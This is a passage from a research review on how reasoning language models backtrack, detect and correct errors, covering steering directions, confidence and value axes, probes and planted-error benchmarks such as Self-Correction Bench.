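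Steering also affected models without reasoning training. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the team amplified the part of the model's activations that already lay along the reflection direction. On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 44.8% to 56.8% and its average answer length from 1,294 to 2,671 tokens. Ward and colleagues counted backtracking words in a different model, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs. An answer can also become longer and better by spelling out more steps, without any reflection. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, steering the other way shortened answers from 3,585 to 2,439 tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 91.2%.

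The reflection direction had little similarity to the model's vector for the token "wait", so it was not simply that word. A direction computed on GPQA science questions worked nearly as well on mathematics, so whatever it represents is common to both subjects.

### An axis for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal estimate of value, which in reinforcement learning means the reward an agent can expect from its current position. If a model has such an estimate, a fall in it would be a reason for the model to change its approach. They built their direction for value without using any revisions.

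The data came from a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games in the style of Qwen3-8B, so the researchers could choose the paragraph at which the player works out the rule. They then took the next paragraph, which the player writes already knowing the rule. In their example, the player turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The dash separates the words written before success is secure from those written after.

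For each layer, the axis is the average difference between the two:

v = (1/|C|) Σ_c [mean of h_t over tokens after − mean of h_t over tokens before]

Here C is the set of games, the sum runs over each game c in it, and h_t is the layer's output at token t. To score a new passage s, the team averaged the cosine similarity between its activations and the axis:

val(s) = (1/|s|) Σ_t cos(h_t, v)

The main analyses use layer 21 of Qwen3-8B. On 25 new criteria, the axis at layers 21 and 22 separated tokens after the deciding one from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But every "after" token also comes later in its paragraph, so an axis that partly tracked position would also score well.

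The test on mathematics is more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 455 AIME questions and counted an answer as backtracking if it contained any of 13 phrases, including "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which 1,584 of the 4,550 answers did. On average, these answers had a lower value than the others at the same distance into the text, and their value dropped sharply just before the phrase. However, the analysis aligns the answers by the position of the phrase, not of a mistake, so a drop before a needless recheck looks the same as a drop before a real correction.

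Steering the activations towards high value reduced the share of answers with a backtracking phrase, and steering them towards low value increased it. On 400 unfinished answers, high-value steering also made the model output "yes" more often when asked whether the answer would be correct. It output "yes" less often when the team inverted the question, so the axis doesn't just promote that word.

If the axis tracks errors, it should separate working programs from broken ones. The team took 225 correct Python solutions to programming problems and made four altered versions of each: one with a logical bug written by GPT-4, one with a syntax error, one with its lines shuffled, and one with its variable names replaced by single characters. They placed each version in the model's response and compared the values along the axis. The correct version scored higher on average in all four comparisons.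 The difference was largest for shuffled lines, with a Cohen's d of 1.05 (the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations), followed by renamed variables at 0.69. Programs with logical bugs or syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct ones.

This axis responds more strongly to consistent renaming than to a logical bug, even though renaming only makes the code look strange and leaves the program working exactly as before. An error detector should respond to the bug and ignore the names. Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the damaged code looks to the original. That explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that the axis tracks how well a text seems to be going more than whether it is right.

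In a further experiment, the team trained 50 copies of the model to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from lists of unrelated items. The share of trials in which the chosen word had the highest value on the axis of any item in the list rose from 21% to 36.2%. In a follow-up, 20 of these models wrote code with fewer comments and type hints when asked to use the favoured word in function and variable names. Steering the model toward high values had the same effect. Using a favoured word doesn't make a program more correct, so "confidence" is a better name than "error" for what the axis measures.

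All the revision experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters. The team acknowledges that an axis built from a single artificial game may reflect quirks of that game.

### Confidence and the word itself

A model's confidence normally drops as the probability of "wait" rises, so a direction built from either signal could encode both. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3, and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

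In the experiment, models followed a candidate answer in the middle of a trace with a backtracking word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" in 52% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. They did so after the last candidate in under 2% of cases. At each candidate, the researchers inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

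They built three directions from this material. The first separates candidates with high and low stated confidence, the second separates the last candidate in a trace from earlier ones, and the third separates candidates after which a backtracking word was probable from those after which it was not. They then steered the models both ways along each direction and measured two outcomes. The table gives the difference between the effects of steering one way and the other, for Olmo, Qwen3 and the distilled model in that order.

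| What the direction separates | Probability of a backtracking word (0 to 1) | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| High and low stated confidence | 0.59, 0.65, 0.74 | 4.7, 4.3, 6.1 |
| Last and earlier candidates | 0.56, 0.64, 0.81 | 1.1, 1.2, 0.6 |
| High and low probability of a backtracking word | 0.79, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 |

All three directions affect how readily the model writes "wait", but only the confidence direction has much effect on stated confidence. If low confidence and readiness to write "wait" were a single signal, the three rows would look alike. The results suggest that low confidence is one cause of the word, since changing confidence changes how readily the model writes it, but changing that readiness has little effect on confidence. The first and second directions are also nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

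Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might only distinguish late candidates from early ones. To check this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from candidates matched for position. The rebuilt direction removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking words.

The link between confidence and stopping is weaker without steering. In Olmo and Qwen3, candidate answers further along the confidence direction were more likely to be the final one, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero. Low confidence makes a "wait" more likely, but a model can also stop without being confident. Some traces end with the model writing that it has spent enough time and will go with its current answer.

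The probability of the text itself is a cruder measure of uncertainty and is harder to interpret. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Aha Moments* that self-reflective sentences tend to contain less probable tokens than the sentences around them, but this describes the revision rather than the step before it. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of the candidate answers and whether the model continued.

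### Predicting the next revision

Steering shows that researchers can provoke a revision, but not whether they can predict one in an undisturbed trace. The main evidence on prediction is *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a study for the 2026 ICLR conference. According to its abstract, the study used an automatic annotator to divide traces into chunks and mark those that revise an earlier step. Only 3% to 10% of chunks revised an earlier step, and they came in clusters.

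Features of the text alone predicted backtracking with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes on the model's activations did better at recognising a backtracking chunk and at predicting whether one would start in the next step. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the other chunks, the best probe caught 47% of the backtracking.

Because backtracking is rare, many of the probe's alarms are false. If 50 chunks in 1,000 backtrack, the probe catches about 24 of them and also flags about 48 of the other 950, so only one alarm in three is correct. The study concludes that backtracking reflects a structured internal state and not just verbal cues, and the probe's advantage over surface features supports this. But the probe was trained on labels for backtracking, not for errors. It could reach the same score by detecting low confidence or recent backtracking, since one revision makes another more likely.

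### A circuit and its removal

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, makes the most ambitious claim about the mechanism. Its abstract describes a four-part circuit in a single model. An evaluator estimates whether the current reasoning is correct, a gate combines this estimate with the output of a sensor, and an actuator then produces the "wait" or "actually". The base model already has the sensor, the evaluator and the actuator, and reinforcement learning adds only the gate.

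This result matches Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model has most of the parts and training connects them, and extends it from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The two results differ on how simple that connection is. In *Backtracking is Decorative*, the gate is spread over many dimensions, and steering along one or a few directions doesn't reproduce it, yet steering along single directions did make the distilled Llama model backtrack. Both results could hold if such a direction acts on an input to the gate rather than on the gate itself.

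"Decorative" refers to an ablation in which removing the internal signal that drives backtracking cut the rate of backtracking roughly in half but left the share of correct answers unchanged. This result held in several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning tasks. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so its wording could be compatible with a small loss in accuracy.

If removing some of a model's backtracking leaves accuracy unchanged, that doesn't show that all backtracking is useless. Suppose a model revises ten times in a typical trace, one of the ten revisions repairs a mistake, and the ablation removes five at random. On average, half of the repairs would disappear, and accuracy should fall unless the model catches the same mistakes later. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the answer didn't depend on the missing revisions or the remaining ones made up for them.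 The remaining five could still be essential, and testing that would require an ablation that removed nearly all backtracking.

Cheng and colleagues obtained a slightly less favourable result by raising confidence instead of removing a signal. Gentle steering from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20% on average, depending on the model, and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell further, from 80.8% to 75.8%, but that is a difference of only six traces in 120. When the team waited 5,000 tokens before steering, Olmo's average loss fell from 2.3 points to 0.7. They suggest that doubt is more useful early in a trace, when the model is still choosing its approach.

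The evaluator is hard to reconcile with the title's claim. If part of the circuit estimates correctness and the gate uses that estimate, revisions should occur where they are needed, and removing them should do harm. One possible explanation is that the model detects a bad line of reasoning but can't find a better one. According to the abstract, the gate also combines its inputs with a sign that depends on the subject, and a preregistered framework predicted this sign in every domain tested. A signal that encourages backtracking in one subject may therefore discourage it in another, which would be odd if the signal simply indicated errors.

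### Error, low confidence or readiness

Low confidence has the best support of the three explanations. The value axis comes from a guessing game and the confidence direction from a request for a number. Although these data are very different, both directions change how often the model interrupts itself and how confident it says it is. Readiness to write "wait" is also part of the signal, but it can't be all of it, because a direction that doesn't favour any backtracking word at layer 10 still causes backtracking.

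The evidence for a specific response to errors is much weaker. It consists mainly of the evaluator in *Backtracking is Decorative* and the small difference in value between correct and buggy code. Confidence is somewhat correlated with correctness, and probes can decode the answer from the activations before the model writes it. A model could therefore revise more often after mistakes simply because it is less confident at those points.

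Models that don't write out their reasoning offer a partial check, because their internal signals can't be preparation for writing "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks which answer to a multiple-choice question leads at each of a series of internal steps. It counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps and a different one later leads for at least three and becomes final. In one version of the model, 32% of the questions showed a reversal. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model may be rejecting superficial matches, but the same pattern would appear if it always started from the closest match and then switched for any reason. Only 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer.

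To tell whether a signal tracks error, low confidence or readiness to write "wait", researchers need cases in which the three differ. They could take one trace and give it three endings: a wrong step that the model rates as almost certain, a correct step that it doubts, and a correct step that it rates as certain but at a place where it usually writes "wait", such as after its first full answer. A signal for error should be high only after the wrong step, and a signal for low confidence only after the doubted one. A signal for readiness should be high after the third ending, and after the others only if the model is also likely to write "wait" there. The endings would have to match in length and wording so that the signal couldn't reflect position or style.

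Ablation would then show which signal the model uses. If an error signal drives revision, removing it should make "wait" rarer after wrong steps without changing how often it follows correct ones. Confident mistakes matter most here. If nothing in the activations distinguishes them from correct steps made with equal confidence, the model has no error detector apart from its confidence.

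## Whether models notice errors planted in their reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model notices errors is to plant one in its reasoning and let the model continue from there. Researchers then know which line is wrong and what the correct line was, and they can also run the model on the intact trace. In a natural trace, they first have to find the mistakes, and they may disagree about where the reasoning went wrong.

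The intact trace is needed for comparison because models also interrupt themselves after correct steps. Suppose a trace has reached "10 + 4 = 14" and an experimenter changes the 14 to 13. If the model writes "wait" in 60 of 100 continuations after 13 and in 50 of 100 after 14, the error accounts for only about 10 of the 60 interruptions. If the counts are 12 and 2, the model interrupts itself much less often, but the error accounts for about 10 of the 12 interruptions.

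A model that leaves the 13 in place may lack the knowledge to recognize the error, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. Experimenters can also distinguish these cases by planting the same error where the model is more likely to flag it.

### One error in two positions

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares errors in a user's message with the same errors in the model's own output. In the first condition, the user writes, "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." In the second, the user asks only the question, and "The answer is 3" appears at the start of the model's turn, as if the model had written it. The model then continues from there. The two conditions differ only in the position of the marker that opens the model's turn.

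Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's message)

An error counts as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, corrected 65.2% of one set of errors when they came from a user and 1.9% when they appeared in its own turn, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 ≈ 0.97. A value of 0 means that the model corrects errors at the same rate in both positions, even if that rate is low.

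The benchmark has three levels of error. The simplest consists of 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. For the middle level, GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into each of 1,313 worked solutions to school word problems. The mistake could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or an error in carrying out a good plan. The third level contains 448 mathematical solutions in which a language model made a genuine mistake.

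Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode turned off. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors they corrected in each condition, including a third in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Level of error | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
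|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems with one planted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Solutions with a genuine mistake | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, corrected 99.7% of the errors when a user made them but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own turn. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap.

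It is less clear that the models treat their own claims more leniently. A user's message always calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just "written" a complete answer can stop, as it does in Tsui's printed example. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment's design can't vary the speaker and the position in the conversation separately, and therefore attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship.

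### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With the added word, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 90.2% of the errors in its own turn, up from 56.7% and close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These models could evidently correct many errors they would otherwise have left alone.

But a correction after the word doesn't show that the models had noticed the error, because the word stops a model from ending its turn and makes a correction the most natural continuation. Every planted answer in the benchmark is also wrong, so a model that retracted every answer, right or wrong, would not be penalized. Forcing a model to reconsider its own answers, many of which are right, could also do harm.

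Reasoning models need less prompting. Their blind spots were mostly small, and some were negative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B corrected 91.6% of the mistakes in the word problems when they appeared in its own turn, compared with 88.9% when they came from a user. The 8-billion-parameter version corrected 90.6% of a user's errors on the trivial questions, but only 46.2% of the same errors in its own turn. Its blind spot was only 0.005 on the solutions with genuine mistakes, but it corrected fewer than half of those mistakes whether they appeared in its own turn or the user's.

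In this benchmark, a model can correct an error without retracting it. After a planted mistake in a word problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began 72.5% of its continuations with "Wait". Qwen3-14B, in reasoning mode, began every continuation on the trivial questions with "In". Its average correction rate over the three levels was 84.3%, so it must have corrected more than half of the trivial errors without opening on a correction word. It may have worked out the answer again without referring to the mistake, so a corrected answer is weak evidence that the model detected an error.

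### An explanation from the training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that models learn from after pretraining. In five widely used fine-tuning collections without reasoning traces, the median example contains none of Tsui's correction markers, such as "wait", "hold on" and "alternatively". In two large collections of traces from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 markers, respectively. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

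To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. Most of the fall came from the model correcting more errors in its own turn, 36.3% instead of 1.9%. A small part came from the model correcting fewer of the users' errors in the word problems, 55.6% instead of 65.2%, which lowers the denominator of the formula. The result fits Kou and colleagues' evidence on where models pick up the word "wait".

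Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the activations of two small models. The same error appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and the difference between the average activations at the end of the error gave a direction that represents whose turn it is. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along this direction, away from its own turn, at a moderate strength raised its correction rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. This was still well below the model's 65.2% correction rate for a user's errors.

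Adding "Wait" greatly increased corrections but barely moved the activations along this direction, so the word must work through some other mechanism. Tsui suggests that the models learned during pretraining to associate "Wait" with passages of re-evaluation.

### Correction during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tests that idea more directly by giving flawed reasoning to models still in pretraining. The team used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, and six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

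To test what the paper calls situational reflection, the team mostly used other language models to introduce small errors into correct solutions until the solutions led to wrong answers. To test self-reflection, it used the checkpoint's own failed attempts. In both cases, it added a trigger such as "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, trained on only 198 billion tokens, continued with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

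The 40 checkpoints and six problem sets make 240 combinations. In 231 of them, the checkpoint reflected on another model's error at least once, and in 154 it reflected on its own error at least once. A single success is weak evidence, especially since some of the problem sets contain thousands of flawed solutions. The trend with training is more informative, since accuracy on the flawed solutions had an average correlation of 0.76 across tasks with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

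Accuracy alone can't show that error detection improved, because a checkpoint with more training is also better at solving the problem from the beginning. The team counted every correct answer as reflection and called it implicit when the text didn't mention the error. They used a language model to identify explicit reflection. It was right in at least 95% of the cases it flagged, but it missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the real ones. Explicit reflection became more common as pretraining progressed and contributed more to the correct answers, which is better evidence than accuracy that the models were learning to respond to mistakes.

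However, the experiment shows what a base model can do after someone else has written "Wait,", not whether it would stop on its own. Together, the two findings suggest that pretraining supplies much of the ability to correct an error, and that later training on reasoning traces makes a model more likely to use that ability without a prompt.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

A model that notices a bad line of reasoning may still fail to get out of it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, measured both abilities with the same material. They mainly used five reasoning models that DeepSeek-AI had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought:

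- An uninformative thought contains only filler, such as "Let me break this down step by step."
- An irrelevant thought works on a completely different question, for example photosynthesis instead of a polynomial.
- A misdirecting thought works on a slightly altered version of the question, such as finding p(6) instead of p(8).
- An incorrect thought works on the right question but makes a mistake and reaches a wrong answer.

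In the recognition test, the model saw a question and a thought and judged whether the thought was good. In the recovery test, the team placed the thought at the start of the model's trace and left the trace open so the model could carry on, object or start again.

Most of the models recognised the first three kinds well, and the larger ones were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts. They were much worse at recovering from planted thoughts. Without a planted thought, every model averaged over 70% accuracy on the five sets of test problems. Every kind of planted thought lowered accuracy, in the most extreme case by 92% of its original value. Irrelevant thoughts caused some of the largest drops, although they were among the easiest to recognise.

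The recognition test helps the model somewhat by specifying the defect to look for, such as whether the thought solved a different question from the one given. The recovery test gives no such hint. Adding a general instruction to spot and correct mistakes made almost no difference to recovery.

Larger models were unexpectedly worse than smaller ones at getting back to the question when the irrelevant thought was short. With only the first 10% of the thought planted, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

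Yang and colleagues then read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model on these short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the successes, the model stopped and wrote that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its reply, after the trace had ended. In the other five, it reached the right answer by chance. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the wrong question.

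Yet 29 of the 30 failed traces contained at least one "aha moment", a point where the model stopped to re-evaluate its reasoning. The model rechecked steps in its solution to the irrelevant problem but never checked whether it was solving the right one. Counting phrases such as "wait" would therefore classify nearly all of these traces as containing revision, even though the model missed the error that made them fail.

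The models were poor at recognising incorrect thoughts, and much worse at judging a flawed solution than at solving the same question from scratch. Ending the planted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. The gains may be larger for the first group because the phrase leads a model to solve the question again, which doesn't require finding the mistake. If the planted thought is about an unrelated question, solving that question again doesn't answer the original one. Even with the phrase, accuracy on incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts reached at most about half of what the models achieved without a planted thought.

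Models can also abandon correct reasoning. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three models correct solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME. According to the abstract, the models disregarded these solutions and kept reasoning, often to a wrong conclusion. Planting a correct solution is a useful control because a model that keeps doubting it can't be responding to an error in it. If models reconsider correct and incorrect solutions alike, then their correcting an incorrect one is weaker evidence that they noticed the error.

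### Planted errors and natural ones

The planted passages in all of these experiments may be unlike anything the model would write. No current model is likely to answer "3" to 1 + 1, and none would begin a polynomial problem with photosynthesis. Yang and colleagues describe the short irrelevant thoughts as far from what the models normally write. A model's reaction to such text may therefore reveal little about how it handles its ordinary mistakes, and the bias could go either way. The model may spot an odd passage more easily than a plausible slip, or it may follow the odd passage because training did not prepare it for a trace that starts on the wrong subject.

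They considered studying natural mistakes instead, which they say would be closer to everyday use, but judged it too hard to find, or even define, every point where a trace goes wrong. The incorrect thoughts they inserted are a partial compromise, since they contain real mistakes that a 1.5-billion-parameter model made while trying to solve the question. That model belongs to the same distilled family as the larger models, so its style should be familiar to them. The larger models still failed to recover from most of the incorrect thoughts, which suggests that unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the poor results.

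Tsui argues that the comparison requires planted errors. A model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may not have known the right answer, whereas correcting an error for a user shows that it can correct that error. Tsui also accepts that the 64.5% figure applies only to the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use.

As a check, Tsui collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the errors, so they could have caught some of the mistakes they had missed.

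The check confirms that the blind spot exists for natural errors, but also shows how much planted errors exaggerate it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 65.2% of the planted mistakes in word problems when they came from a user, but only 9.9% of its own mistakes in one collection of mathematical reasoning. The problems differ in difficulty, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, for most of the errors that these small models leave in place, putting the error in a user's message doesn't help. The models either lack the knowledge to correct it or fail to apply that knowledge wherever the error appears.

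*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* also reports that checkpoints succeeded less often on their own errors than on introduced ones. However, its self-reflection sets are deliberately hard, because they contain only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) looked for noticed and unnoticed errors in ordinary traces, without planting any. They tested eight models on tasks such as medical diagnosis and detective stories, where the model has to infer the best explanation of the evidence. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, divided each trace into steps and counted backtracking steps and unresolved contradictions. In a backtracking step, the model explicitly recognises an error or contradiction in its earlier reasoning and changes direction. An unresolved contradiction is a claim that a later part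 of the trace contradicts without the model acknowledging it.

Unresolved contradictions and backtracking were both more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. The difference appeared from the first steps for contradictions and around the middle for backtracking. Noticing an error therefore didn't usually go with getting the answer right. Traces were compared within each problem set, not within each question, so harder questions could be producing both more backtracking and more wrong answers.

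Dividing one count by the other wouldn't give a detection rate, because a false claim that nothing later contradicts appears in neither count. The judge also labeled some steps as backtracking that don't meet the definition. In one trace about a murder, it marked a step in which Gemini-3.8-Flash re-examines whether a suspect had the opportunity but doesn't admit an earlier mistake. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's output by hand but did not systematically measure its accuracy.

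The judge found backtracking in only one of 684 traces from GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model. The model may reason in short, direct steps on these tasks. But some of its printed traces are brief paragraphs under bold headings, much like the summaries that OpenAI supplies in place of raw reasoning. If the judge was reading summaries, the model may have noticed and corrected errors that the summaries left out.

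## Whether the answer changes after a "wait"

A model's answer may stay the same after a "wait". To measure how often it changes, researchers need to know what the model would answer at many points in the trace, including points where it hasn't written an answer.

### Three ways to follow an answer

The most direct method is to compare successive candidate answers, but it shows nothing before the first full answer.

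Researchers can also cut the trace at any point, add a phrase such as "The final result is", and make the model answer immediately. In the invented trace about two numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 84, line 3 ends at d = 4. If they cut the trace there, the model might already give 14 a high probability, although 14 doesn't appear until line 5. But the added phrase puts the model in a position it wouldn't have reached by itself. The model also does some extra computation as it processes the phrase, and may work out something that it hadn't worked out before the cut.

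A probe predicts the final answer from the activations without changing the text. It works best on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers to learn.

### Most candidates repeat the previous one

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) extracted candidate answers from the traces of eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five math problem sets, ranging from the fairly easy MATH-500 to AIME. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426. A program then marked each candidate true (T) or false (F), which gives five possible transitions between one candidate and the next.

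| Transition | What happens to the answer | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| T → T | a right answer stays right | confirmatory |
| F → F, same | a wrong answer comes back unchanged | confirmatory |
| F → T | a right answer replaces a wrong one | corrective |
| F → F, different | one wrong answer replaces another | neither |
| T → F | a wrong answer replaces a right one | neither |

Over 90% of the transitions were confirmatory in every model, and corrective transitions usually made up less than 2%. The invented trace, with the candidates 6, 14 and 14, is very unusual because one of its two transitions is corrective.

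These figures leave out slips that a model corrects before it states its first candidate.

The 2% figure also understates how useful corrections are. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with six candidate answers each, which makes 500 transitions. If 80 of the first candidates are right and the model later corrects four of the 20 wrong ones, only 0.8% of the transitions are corrective, but they fix a fifth of the answers that were initially wrong.

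A better measure is the difference in accuracy between the first candidate and the final answer. Averaged over the five problem sets, it was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and average length fell from 15,125 to 10,601 tokens. The model got 19.1% of the questions wrong with early stopping, so letting it continue corrected a net fifth of those errors. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the detector, which could have stopped some traces at a line that wasn't an answer.

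The models stated more candidates on easy problems than on hard ones, and stated the first one earlier in the trace. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, but the early-stopping results complicate this. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate saved 49% of the tokens on MATH-500 (about 2,800 per problem) and 29% on the 2024 AIME (about 5,400 per problem). The model therefore wrote about twice as much after its first answer on the harder AIME problems. The models may state more candidates on easy problems because a short solution takes only a few lines to repeat.

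Training on traces with many candidate answers improves accuracy, even though later candidates rarely change the answer. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after each of the first six candidates and fine-tuned two models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on traces with six candidates gave an accuracy about 4 points higher than training on traces with one. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3 points. The team suggests that the longer traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

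Adding corrective examples to the training data didn't teach the models to correct themselves. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, whether none or all of the training traces contained a correction. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to fine-tuning in the two models the team compared before and after it. First candidates improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while later revision added 0.3 and 0.1 points.

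### Changing the method or checking a result

Comparing candidates doesn't distinguish between a model that tries a new method and one that adds up the same numbers again. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to separate the two in traces from four reasoning models. They call a step a "rethink" if it changes the strategy, which covers approach switches and most backtracking, and a "recheck" if it tests a result the model has already derived, whether or not that result is wrong.

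In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of reflective steps, with larger shares on easier problem sets. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks found no error. Most of these rechecks concerned intermediate results, so the pattern Kang and colleagues found for finished answers also holds earlier in the trace.

The share of rechecks that find an error depends on how the rechecks are collected. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues gathered 10,000 rechecks from traces on older competition problems, again with GPT-5 as the judge. About 30% found an error, compared with 5% to 15% in the original analysis. The gap could be due to the different problems or to the team's decision to drop cases that GPT-5 couldn't classify. In both analyses, a clear majority of rechecks were confirmatory.

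The experiment tested which rechecks a model can do without. When a classifier detected the start of a recheck, the team inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and to proceed. Doing this at every detected recheck shortened the traces of three models by 11% to 13% and lowered their average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

In the selective version, the software looked up the 30 most similar cases in the collection and blocked the recheck only if rechecking had been unnecessary in more than 80% of them. This still shortened traces by 8% to 9%. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, changes too small to support much of a conclusion.

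The wording of the inserted sentence mattered. After a plain "No need to check", a model could write "Wait, but let me check" and start again.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, classified each "wait" by its position instead of its content. They cut traces at many points, forced an answer at each, and calculated the probability of the correct answer digit by digit. For the answer 14, this is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability of "4" after "1". In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability usually rose suddenly. They located the jump at the point where the average of the next four readings most exceeded the average of the previous four.

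A "wait" before the jump is a "rethink" in their terms, and one after it is a "recall". The labels depend only on position, not on whether the model changes strategy, so a "wait" that only rechecks a sum counts as a "rethink" if it comes before the jump. The "waits" after the jump are mostly confirmatory, since they often introduce a double check of an answer that already has a high probability.

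How often they do so depends on the training. Hwang and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump, but a "wait" in the distilled model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. A thousand examples seem enough to teach a model to write "wait" but not where the word is useful.

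Hwang and colleagues point out that their analysis is correlational, so the jump might have come without the "wait". They also blocked the models from using a group of words that were more common in wrong traces, including "wait" and "alternatively". Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in the distilled model and rose from 70.2% to 71.2% in s1.1-32B. The blocked words also included "if" and "in", so the drop can't be attributed to "wait" alone.

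### Answers that are settled before the reasoning begins

Hwang and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer, whereas Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. They used three methods on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b: a probe, forced answers, and a "monitor". The monitor was another language model that read the trace so far and named the option the reasoning model had settled on, if any. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond.

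A probe that used only one token's activations was right at most 32% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The team therefore used a probe that learns which earlier tokens to weight most. On MMLU, the best version of this probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace.

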